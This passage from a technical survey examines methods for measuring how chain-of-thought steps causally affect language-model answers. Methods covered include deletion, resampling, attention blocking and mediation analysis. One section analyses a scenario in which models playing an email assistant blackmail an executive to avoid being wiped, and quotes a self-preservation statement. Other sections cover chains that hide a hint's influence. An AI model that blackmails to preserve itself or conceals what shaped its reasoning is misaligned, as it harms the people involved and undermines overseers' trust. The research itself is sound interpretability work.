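This evaluation shows that the scores predict the results of further deletions when the later text stays the same, but the scores don't measure total effects. In the opening example, deleting "4 × 6 = 24" leaves "24 − 10 = 14" in place, so the answer 14 is still easy to predict. The first step therefore gets little credit, even though the model might not have written the second step without it.

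AttriCoT would give the first step credit for the second, and the second step credit for the answer. Multiplying the two scores does not give the path-specific effect along S1 → S2 → Y, although it would in an ordinary linear model, because the output of the first equation is not the input to the second. The first score measures a change in the log probability of the second step's existing words, and the second score measures what happens if those words are deleted.

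In another test, Li and colleagues took 1,733 chains and replaced a confabulated step with text of the same length from a chain for another question, keeping the later text. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a random step elsewhere lowered it by 2.1 points. Even that loss is small, probably because the remaining text often contained what the model needed.

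They conclude that the model actively ignores confabulated steps, but their results for individual benchmarks contradict this. Replacing the step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on the BBH task of tracking shuffled objects. The average is near zero partly because these effects cancel out.

### Steps that depend on one another

A linear model assumes that deleting a step has the same effect whichever other steps are present. Leave-one-out deletion cannot test this assumption because it produces only as many distinct results as the model has unknowns. For a unit with ten predecessors, the model has to estimate ten credit scores and one constant from eleven results, one for the full text and one for each deletion. It therefore fits perfectly whatever the results are. Unless the analyst adds a penalty for large scores, each score equals the drop in log probability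 when that predecessor is deleted.

In a simplified version of Gao's case, three steps state the same value, and the answer is always right if enough of them are correct and always wrong otherwise. The table shows the credit each method would give, using the probability of the right answer as the outcome and treating an altered copy like a missing one.

| Correct copies needed | Leave-one-out, each copy | True-Thinking Score, last copy | Shapley share, each copy |
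|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Three | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Removing all three copies always produces a change of 1, but the leave-one-out credits add up to 0 if the model needs only one copy, 0 if it needs two, and 3 if it needs all three. The True-Thinking Score detects the last copy when any one copy is enough, because altering the context removes the other two. If the model needs two, the last copy matters only when exactly one of the others is right, and the score never tests that case.

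Wei and colleagues also tried a version of AttriCoT that adds deletions of random pairs of units, with as many pairs as single deletions, but it improved their results only slightly. This is weak evidence that steps rarely interact, since a chain with 100 units has 4,950 pairs and the method would try only 100 of them. More deletions would not make the equation hold either. In the case where two of the three copies are needed, fitting the linear model to all single and double deletions gives each copy a credit of 0.625, for a total of 1.875.

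Deleting many low-scoring steps together tests more directly whether they were backups for one another. If they were, removing them all should lower accuracy even though removing any one did not. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains on MATH and removed up to half of them, starting with the lowest scores. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, but it fell quickly when they started with the highest scores. This suggests the model could do without most of the low-scoring steps, at least while the others remained. However, a step that states the answer is likely to score highly and survive the pruning, and the model could then copy the answer from it without using the rest of the chain.

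## Experiments that resample the rest of the chain

An experimenter who edits a step by hand may insert text the model would never have written. Resampling avoids this problem. The experimenter cuts the chain just before a step, lets the model write that step and everything after it again, and repeats this many times. The answers show what usually happens from that point on.

### Choosing the comparison

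Let V(i) be the probability that the model reaches a particular answer if it keeps the first i steps and writes the rest afresh. The total effect of step i, compared with what the model typically writes in its place, is

V(i) − V(i − 1)

All later steps can respond in both terms, so the difference includes every route from the step to the answer.

Comparing the rewrites with the original run's answer instead can give credit to steps that don't affect the answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with an invented four-step run. The first and third steps are irrelevant coin flips. The second is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and tool call values.

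Suppose both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. Rewriting everything from the retrieval onward gives an average outcome of 0.5, so the retrieval appears to have an effect of 0.5. But rewriting from the first coin flip onward also gives 0.5, because it redraws the retrieval too, so the coin flip gets the same credit. Comparing V(i) with V(i − 1) fixes this. The average is still 0.5 when only the coin flip is kept, so the coin flip's effect is 0. It rises to 0.95 when the retrieval is kept as well, so the retrieval's effect is 0.45.

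Mahale's own remedy is to reuse the original run's random draws for the later steps, which also gives irrelevant steps an effect of exactly 0. But a step that matters can also get 0. In the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the retrieval, the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns, even though the retrieval has a direct effect of 0.25 when the tool call stays fixed. A step can also get 0 because it never varied. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the tool call would produce the same action every time, so the experiment could not measure its influence.

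Over a whole chain, the differences V(i) − V(i − 1) add up to the final outcome minus V(0), so they can be read as shares of credit. Each share measures only how much better or worse a step is than the model's usual alternatives at that point. If a plan makes a calculation inevitable, the plan gets all the credit and the calculation none, even if the plan helps only by leading to the calculation.

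An experimenter would have to change the plan and keep the calculation, or keep the plan and change the calculation, to find out how much of the plan's effect passes through the calculation. Resampling never does this, because the model always writes the later steps to follow the plan it is given. Even an experiment that changes only one of them usually can't identify the whole effect through a much later step, because of recanting witnesses, which are steps in between that the plan affects and that influence the answer both through the later step and by other routes.

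### Forced answers and full rewrites

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten problems from the MATH benchmark that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They generated 100 rewrites of each sentence.

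They measured how much a sentence changed the distribution of answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log[p(a)/q(a)]

summed over the possible answers a. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. In the table, Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place, A is the answer when Sᵢ stays, and A′ is the answer when the model replaces it.

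| Score | Text after the sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-answer importance | None: the model must answer at once | D(p(answer before Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer after Sᵢ)) |
| Resampling importance | Rewritten | D(p(A′) ‖ p(A)) |
| Counterfactual importance | Rewritten | D(p(A′ given that Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)) |

Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

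One problem, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the scores differ. The model first multiplied five digits by four to get 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of success fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't detect this rise because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

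### Filtering out rewrites that repeat the sentence

Replacement sentences often repeat the original in slightly different words, which hides the original's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used a small model to represent each sentence as a list of numbers, and counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their lists was below 0.8, the median between original and replacement sentences.

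This filter doesn't introduce confounding, because the text before the sentence is fixed and the replacement is the first thing to change. But it changes the comparison more for some sentences than for others. Replacements for plans and expressions of uncertainty often differed in meaning from the original, while replacements for calculations did so less often. The few calculation replacements that do differ may be unusual, such as a sudden change of method. The filter may also treat "16² = 256" and "16² = 265" as the same sentence and discard the replacements that would show the effect of a wrong calculation.

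The finding that planning matters more than calculation is therefore best read as showing where the model has real alternatives. The answer can still depend on the numbers, since it was often wrong when Jia and Mu altered them in multistep arithmetic.

Bogdan and colleagues warn that the scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten rewrites differ from the original. The scores are also biased upward, because KL divergence can't be negative and so random variation increases it. With two possible answers, two sets of 100 rewrites from the same distribution have a divergence of about 0.01 on average. If filtering leaves only ten rewrites in one set, the average is about 0.055. A sentence can therefore look important simply because the model rarely writes anything else there.

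### Blocking attention to a sentence

Resampling can also measure the effect of one sentence, Sᵢ, on a later one. Bogdan and colleagues took the probability that a sentence with the later sentence's meaning appears when Sᵢ stays, and subtracted the probability when the model replaces Sᵢ with something different. In a problem about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model later decided to go through each step again. This is a total effect, and much of it may pass through the sentences in between.

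To isolate direct effects, they kept the whole text and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence in every layer. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed in each later sentence. The words in between stay the same, so the effect can't pass through changes in wording. It can still pass through the model's internal states at those words, which can change because they no longer draw on the blocked sentence.

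The attention-blocking measure was positively correlated with the resampling measure in 19 of the 20 chains. The average rank correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues take this as support for the measures, since blocking attention should capture direct effects and resampling captures total effects.

If the two measures capture different effects, a low correlation between them is no reason to reject either. A sentence can strongly influence a distant one through intermediate steps, which the model attends to instead of the original sentence when it writes the later one. The higher correlation for nearby sentences fits this explanation, since there are fewer steps in between. But for the same reason, the correlation is weak evidence that blocking attention measures direct effects accurately. Random variation in the rewrites and unnatural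 behaviour caused by blocking attention would also lower it. A better check would be to replace the sentence with one the model might have written, keep the text in between, and measure how the probability of the later sentence changes.

Bogdan and colleagues also examined attention without blocking it, and found that some attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention pattern) concentrate on a few earlier sentences, especially plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling 512 of these heads lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while disabling the same number of other heads in each layer lowered it to 37.3%. The result suggests that these heads matter for solving problems, but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to have large effects. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated at only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences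 in the resampling experiment.

### Ideas that come back

A model can drop a sentence and make the same point three sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this persistence, which they call resilience:

1. Cut the chain at the sentence and let the model rewrite the rest.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, cut the chain there and rewrite again. Otherwise stop.

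The resilience score is the number of times the idea returns. They also calculate a sentence's importance using only rewrites in which its content never reappears:

D(p(A′ given that no Tⱼ with j ≥ i resembles Sᵢ) ‖ p(A))

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues, in which the model plays an email assistant called Alex. The emails reveal that an executive plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each of four models, Macar and colleagues took 20 chains that led to blackmail and generated 100 rewrites per sentence.

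All types of sentence had similar importance until the analysis accounted for removed ideas that return later in the chain, after which plans stood out. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds of rewriting, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, that is a shift of two to four percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 rewrites.

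The high score for plans is less secure, because selecting rewrites by their later content can make a sentence seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that after a sentence is removed, the model follows a hostile line of reasoning in 60% of rewrites and a cooperative one in 40%. It always blackmails in the hostile line and never in the cooperative one, whether or not the sentence reappears. If the sentence reappears in 90% of hostile rewrites and in no cooperative ones, the rewrites without it are 6% of the original total in the hostile line and 40% in the cooperative one. Selecting only these makes the blackmail rate appear to fall from 60% to 13%, although the sentence has no effect.

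Rewriting from the point where the idea returns reduces this bias, because it keeps the hostile reasoning that came before. Some bias remains if the experimenter leaves out cases where the idea keeps returning, because a plan to blackmail is likely to keep returning in exactly those rewrites that end in blackmail.

This bias would tend to exaggerate importance, so it is unlikely to explain the near-zero result for self-preservation. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation statements and again found almost no effect. They suggest that these statements are rationalisations, but caution that the result doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences the models. The prompt describes the planned wipe, so a model could respond to that threat without writing that it wants to survive.

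### Sentences the model might have written

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's other chains. For the on-policy edits, they had the model generate many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

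The off-policy edits had effects close to zero on average. The on-policy edits had much larger effects, and some eliminated the unwanted behaviour. The next table shows the share of insertions that the model ignored in the text immediately afterwards, and includes results from a similar test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
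| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than other edits in the two decision-making scenarios but more often in mathematics, so on-policy edits don't always have an advantage. Part of the advantage may also come from the sentences' content. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything, while a resampled "However, that's speculative" was a response to a particular idea about using the executive's passcode.

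Both kinds of experiment measure total effects, but of different changes. Comparing a step the model wrote with the model's own alternatives is the better way to test whether that step made a difference. Off-policy edits are more useful for predicting what happens when somebody tampers with the chain.

### Transplanting the start of a hinted chain

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to track a hint's influence. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor endorsed a wrong answer, running each version 100 times. They selected 40 questions for which the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then, for every value of i, they pasted the chain's first i sentences after the unhinted question and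 had the model finish 100 times.

Averaged over hinted chains, this procedure would estimate the effect of letting the hint influence the first i steps and nothing else. In a two-step chain with i = 1, the average outcome is

E[Y(h0, S1(h1), S2(h0, S1(h1)))]

Both occurrences of S1 are the version written with the hint, so there is no recanting witness. The experimenter uses the hinted prompt to generate S1 and the plain prompt to generate S2 and the answer. This is one of the eight edge-consistent settings. The resulting effect combines the routes H → S1 → Y and H → S1 → S2 → Y.

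The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as the transplanted part grew longer, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

However, they chose each chain because it ended in the hinted answer. An unhinted chain that happened to reach the same answer would also make that answer more likely as more of it was pasted in, since its last sentences nearly settle the matter. Some of the rise is therefore due to the selection, and separating it from the hint's influence would require transplanting such unhinted chains as a comparison. With only one chain per question, the results also describe the effects of those particular beginnings and may not match the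 average for hinted chains. (How much of the hint's total effect passes through the chain is a separate question that requires complete chains.)

### Whether a step was necessary and sufficient

A step's average effect does not show how often the answer depended on it. Yu and colleagues address this with the probability that a step was both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the answer would be right with the original chain and wrong with an altered one:

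PNS = P(Y(S) = 1, Y(S′) = 0)

Here S is the original chain, S′ contains an incorrect replacement for one step and newly written text after it, and Y is 1 if the answer is right. Let p₁ be the probability of a right answer with S and p₀ the probability with S′. Since the definition combines two runs, these probabilities generally give only a range:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.6, the PNS is between 0.3 and 0.4. Yu and colleagues get a single value in two ways. The first is to assume monotonicity, meaning that an incorrect step can never turn a wrong answer into a right one. The PNS is then p₁ − p₀, or 0.3 here. This is a strong assumption, because an obvious error could prompt the model to check its work and catch another mistake. The second way is to consider only chains that always lead to the right answer. For these chains p₁ = 1, so both bounds equal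 1 − p₀ and they don't need to assume monotonicity.

They also assume that each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps, which is reasonable for an ordinary sampler. A complete chain that contains the right result nearly always produces the right answer, so p₁ = 1 is often a good approximation.

S keeps all the original later steps while S′ rewrites them, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the replaced step. Suppose a chain contains an irrelevant remark at a point from which the model succeeds 60% of the time. Replacing the remark and rewriting the rest gives an estimate of 0.4, even though the remark has no effect. The same error gave credit to the coin flip in Mahale's example. To measure the remark's contribution, the experimenter must also keep the remark and rewrite everything after it.

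The practical estimate departs from the definition in other ways. Yu and colleagues require the replacement and the later text to differ in meaning from the original, so the model cannot recover by repeating the step. They also use another model to judge whether each rewrite is coherent and logical, so a low score does not necessarily mean a wrong answer.

They use these estimates to remove steps that appear unnecessary. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, this shortened chains for grade-school math problems from an average of 114 tokens to 27, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Chains for AIME competition problems shrank only from 531 tokens to 523. The procedure has access to the correct answers, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

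Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, applied the same approach to ten questions. Removing the lowest-scoring steps raised the average PNS from 0.41 to 0.88, and they conclude that the original chains contained many dispensable steps. However, removing those steps was bound to raise the average somewhat. A low score also shows only that the model could succeed another way, not that it ignored the step in the original run.

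A safer figure is the share of right answers that depended on the step. If the model succeeds in 90% of runs that keep the step and rewrite the rest, and in 60% of runs that replace the step, that share is at least a third. This lower bound is called the excess fraction, and Bürger and colleagues use it for facts in the prompt. They also have the model answer without a chain, and count the chain as a whole as necessary if the probability of the same answer is then below 1%.

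### Rollouts, tokens and budgets

A rewrite that starts at a random point in a 4,200-token chain needs roughly 2,100 tokens on average, if the full chain stays about as long as the original. At 100 rewrites for each of 144 sentences, one chain takes around 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues name this amount of computation as the main limitation of resampling and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

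Even with 100 rewrites, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If an experimenter tests 144 sentences at the usual 5% threshold, about seven will appear to have an effect by chance.

Spreading the rewrites over many chains can reduce the computation needed to learn about types of sentences. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, rewrote each chain once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the chance of a "yes" after one of its sentences. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised that chance by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

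These effects differ greatly from correlations. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no causal effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A separate regression in the same paper attributed 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male applicants to which sentences appeared. That figure warrants caution because a regression can give credit to sentences that only state the decision.

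Limits on the length of continuations can also create misleading effects. If a model has only 1,024 tokens to finish, its chance of success may jump at some sentence simply because the remaining work now fits. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested for this by comparing continued chains with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The experiment ran two small models on each of 89 mathematics problems, with four continuations at each cutting point. Four continuations give only a rough estimate of the chance of success, since a model with a 50% chance gets at least three out of four right 31% of the time.

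Only one of the 178 combinations met Bulut's criteria for a prefix that gave the model something a fresh attempt could not. The continued chain had to beat fresh attempts with the same total budget by at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens had to be unable to reliably solve the problem. The existing text still helped in a separate comparison of nine long chains, where continuing beat starting again every time at an equal total budget, although fresh attempts with more tokens usually caught up.

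## Splitting a prompt's influence into a part through the chain and a part around it

A hint in the prompt (H) can change the answer (Y) directly or by changing what the model writes in its chain. Experimenters can separate these two effects cleanly if they treat the whole chain as a single variable, S. The causal graph then has only three arrows: H → S, S → Y and H → Y. Because only one arrow leaves S, the calculation never requires S to take two values at once. The sampler's separate noise provides the independence that the formulas require.

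### Four combinations of prompt and chain

The procedure has four steps:

1. Have the model write some chains with the hint in the prompt and some without it.
2. Cut each chain off before it states an answer.
3. Paste every chain after both versions of the prompt.
4. Read the probability of the hinted answer each time, and average it within each combination.

In the invented example of the persuasive sentence, the averages are:

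| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Hint in the prompt | 0.34 | 0.76 |

The difference down the first column is the natural direct effect, 0.16, and the difference across the first row is the natural indirect effect, 0.24. The direct effect is 0.34 when the hint also acts through the chain (second column), and the indirect effect is 0.42 when the hint also acts directly (second row). Reading a probability takes far less computation than writing a chain, so there is little reason to omit any of the four averages.

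Reporting only the two natural effects can mislead. Suppose that either the hint in the prompt or a hinted chain is enough to change the answer. The top left average is then 0 and the other three are 1. Both natural effects are 1, so the hint's influence seems to pass entirely through the chain and also entirely around it. This happens because replacing the chain makes no difference when the hint is in the prompt, as the bottom row shows.

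Step 2 matters because the model can copy the answer from a chain that ends with "so the answer is B". The direct effect then shrinks toward zero, no matter how much the earlier reasoning contributed. But cutting the chain too early removes reasoning the model needs.

### Changing the question instead of adding a hint

Paul and colleagues made an early version of this split in 2024, changing the question itself rather than adding a hint. Their indirect effect is the fall in accuracy when the question stays the same but the chain comes from the altered question. Their direct effect is the fall when the chain stays and the question changes. They measured both for two large models using the models' own chains:

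| Task | Model | Indirect effect (percentage points) | Direct effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

GPT-4's indirect effect on GSM8K was low because the model tended to treat the swapped chain as wrong and go on to write correct steps. The swapped chain was therefore only the first part of the reasoning that led to the answer, and the model wrote the rest with the original question in its prompt. Forcing an answer immediately after the swapped chain would have prevented this.

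Paul and colleagues also gave chains written by GPT-4 to twelve models and reported "controlled indirect effects", a quantity that is not among Pearl's definitions. It is the effect of swapping one given chain for another while keeping the question fixed, and it depends heavily on which model wrote the chains. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT lost 15.3 points when the swapped chains were its own but only 2.6 when they were GPT-4's.

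On GSM8K, swapping the chain lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 27.5 points in the base version and by only 1.4 in the chat version. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models rely less on their chains. The chat version may also have detected that the chain did not fit the question, which would suggest that it processed the chain closely.

The measured indirect effect was smaller on longer problems. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 66.9 points with two reasoning steps to 37.5 with six. Models usually solve fewer of the longer problems, and accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied less on longer chains.

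### Hints that the chain never mentions

A chain can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this on three sets of questions: ARC-Easy, OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and later ran Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B on the last two sets. They gave the hint in one of three ways:

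- **Professor:** a sentence said that a Stanford professor favoured an option.
- **Metadata:** XML data in the prompt named the option.
- **Black squares:** squares marked the option, as they also marked the right answers in the prompt's worked examples.

In one case, the question was whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that the coin would probably sink, and answered no. With the professor's hint, it wrote that the flowing mercury would pull the coin along, and answered yes, without ever mentioning the professor.

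Zaman and Srivastava then combined prompts with and without the hint with chains generated from each kind of prompt. They used only those chains from hinted prompts that didn't mention the hint, and computed 95% intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples. For the professor hint, the interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The chains raised the probability of the professor's option even when the prompt contained no hint. The indirect effect also differed from zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both of its sets and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA.

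The balance between the two effects varied with the model and the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma's direct effect was significantly larger than its indirect effect on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while Llama-3-8B's indirect effect was larger on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The metadata hint acted mostly around the chain, and the black squares mostly through it.

A simpler test, which keeps the hint and replaces the chain with three dots, gave a similar contrast. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the metadata option on 488 of 500 OpenbookQA questions. In 471 of these cases the chain did not acknowledge the hint, and replacing the chain changed only one answer. With black squares as the hint on ARC-Easy, replacing the chain changed 58 of Llama-3.2-3B's 95 answers.

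Some of the indirect effect may have nothing to do with the hint's content. Zaman and Srivastava always hinted at an option that the model had not chosen without a hint, so that option's probability usually started low and had more room to rise than to fall. Suppose adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt changed the chain enough to flip the answer on 5% of yes-or-no questions. The new answer would always be the "hinted" one, so the indirect effect would be about 0.05. Chains written after an irrelevant sentence would be a better baseline, though this problem does not obviously explain why the three hints behaved so differently.

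Their sample chains also end by stating an answer. If those endings stayed in the pasted text, part of the indirect effect comes from the model copying that answer. This influence still passes through the chain, but it is weak evidence of how much the earlier reasoning mattered.

They also report that chains can act by making the other options less likely, as well as by making the hinted option more likely. This adds less than it seems to, because the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1. The two changes can differ in size only if the model becomes more or less likely to write something that isn't an option.

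With the metadata hint, however, Qwen-3-32B's indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions. The chains it wrote with the hint made the hinted option less likely when pasted after the question without the hint. Yet the hint moved the model to that option on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions. The effects through the chain and around it can evidently oppose each other, which can't be seen from the total effect alone.

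### Holding the chain's computation fixed

Pasting an old chain after a new prompt keeps the chain's words the same, but the network recomputes its internal states for those words while attending to the hint in the new prompt. A direct effect measured this way therefore includes any influence the hint has through those states.

Bürger and colleagues blocked it in their diagnosis task, where Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions after reading 22 facts about a patient. They studied two facts. One was the patient's sex, and the other was a line recording whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. Both affected how often the model gave the right diagnosis, although its chains almost never used either in their stated reasoning. For each patient, they took 1,000 chains written with the fact missing from the prompt, and then proceeded as follows:

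1. Run the network on the prompt without the fact, the chain and the words "The final answer is:", and store the keys and values.
2. Run it on the prompt with the fact, and store the keys and values for that prompt.
3. Combine the new prompt's states with the old states of the chain and the closing words.
4. Recompute only the last token before the answer, and read the probability of the right diagnosis.

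The fact can then influence the answer only through the computation at that one token.

The two prompts have different lengths, so the positions in their stored states do not match. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens without the fact and 410 with it. The old chain's keys encode positions starting at 401. Bürger and colleagues would number the longer prompt from −9 to 400, so that the chain still comes directly after it. This is harmless because the model's position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens.

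Rounding was a less obvious problem. Graphics processors use different routines for short and long texts, and the resulting rounding differences shifted some probabilities by up to about 0.1. Bürger and colleagues avoided this by computing both sets of states in runs of equal length. Anyone who combines cached states without this precaution could mistake a rounding error for a direct effect.

They also had to decide where to cut each chain. Early in the chain, the model has not done enough reasoning to reach the right diagnosis with or without the fact. By the end, the chain usually states an answer. They tested 20 evenly spaced points and chose the first one after which the model's most probable answer no longer changed. The table gives the average direct effect at that point as a share of the total effect.

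| Fact | Words and internal states fixed | Only words fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | 7% | 8% |
| Query about thyroxine | 14% | 22% |

For the thyroxine line, letting the network recompute the states raised the direct effect from 14% to 22% of the total. This extra influence passed through internal states while the chain's words stayed the same. Some of it may have passed through the states of the closing words, which could also change.

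Most of each fact's influence seems to have depended on the fact being in the prompt while the model wrote the chain. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect leaves 86% to 93% of the total. This difference would be the indirect effect with the fact present if both effects were measured on the same outcome, but the total effect is measured on the final answer and the direct effect on the answer at the cut.

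The choice of cut probably also makes the direct effect look smaller. In most chains, the probability of the right diagnosis rose in a sudden jump, and the method measures the effect after the model has settled on an answer. By then, a fact that could have changed the answer just before the jump may no longer matter. The averages also come from only 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine line. The exact shares are therefore less certain than the conclusion that most of the influence went through the chain.

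### Writing the hint into the chain

For a hint to act through the chain, the prompt must change the chain and the chain must change the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested only the second link. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted an instruction into the models' reasoning to leave out an item that the model nearly always included, such as Einstein. The stated reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name).

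They used 50 questions and generated 100 answers per question in each condition. The table shows the percentage of answers that still included the item.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

Without the instruction, the item was too stable for chance to explain these drops. The drops are total effects of the inserted text, since the models could continue reasoning before they answered. The experiment shows that text in the chain can control the answer. But the inserted text is an order rather than a piece of reasoning, and the models might never have written it themselves, so the results do not show how much a hint in the prompt would normally influence the answer through the chain.

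In a case study, Hao and colleagues also varied where an instruction to omit Lincoln appeared. The model attributed the omission to the user's wishes when the instruction was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the instruction was in the reasoning.

They also asked the models why the item was missing. After the extreme instruction, the models acknowledged its influence in 1.0% to 17.9% of answers, so asking a model what influenced it cannot replace measuring the effects.

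### Whether the reasoning is in the text

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that a model reasons mainly through a sequence of internal states, which the written chain only partly reflects. Wang compares this view with two rivals, that the model reasons mainly through the text itself and that extra computation helps whatever form it takes.

Wang proposes the latent view as a default assumption. Wang says it would count against this view if carefully matched experiments repeatedly showed that changing the text had more effect than changing internal states, or if extra computation alone produced the same gains. Wang also makes an exception for tasks that force the model to work through an explicit plan or other written structure.

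To test the three views, Wang compared methods that work on the text, methods that steer internal states and methods that add computation, using three models and similar compute budgets. Steering internal states gave the best accuracy on grade-school math, by 1.9 percentage points. Text methods were best by 2.3 points on HotpotQA, where the setup made a written search plan part of the task. Adding computation was best by 3.4 points on MATH, and no method was clearly best on code problems. These results show which method helps most on each task, but that method does not necessarily act on whatever the model normally uses to reason.

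In a second test, which is closer to the question, Wang either kept the relevant internal states and corrupted the text, or kept the text and removed the states. Keeping the states was better by 4.9 points on grade-school math, but keeping the text was better by 1.9 points on HotpotQA. The comparison favours internal states because text can affect later tokens only through them, so removing the states may also remove information the model had taken from its chain.

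Other evidence suggests that internal states contain more information than the text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the state of a single chain token into another run on GSM8K problems. Some of these copies led the model to reason successfully with much shorter output. But a state that can produce the right answer in a new run may not have produced it in the original one. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) treats the states as the mediator and replaces those at the chain's positions with states from a run without a chain.

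The thyroid results allow a more direct test of the latent view, in which a fact acts through internal states and the words only describe them. If this view is right, putting the fact back in the prompt and recomputing the states should restore most of the fact's influence, even if the chain keeps its old words. This restored only 8% of the influence for sex and 22% for the thyroxine line, so most of the influence apparently required different words.

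Wang's exception does not cover this case, since nobody forced the model to use a written plan. The case is therefore evidence against the latent view as a default, though it involves only one model and two facts, and the late cut weakens it further. The metadata hint fits Wang's view better, because Llama-3.3-70B nearly always gave the same answer when its chain was replaced by dots. A sensible default probably depends on whether the model can reach the answer without writing anything, and the thyroid experiment used only cases where it could not.

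### From the whole chain to a single step

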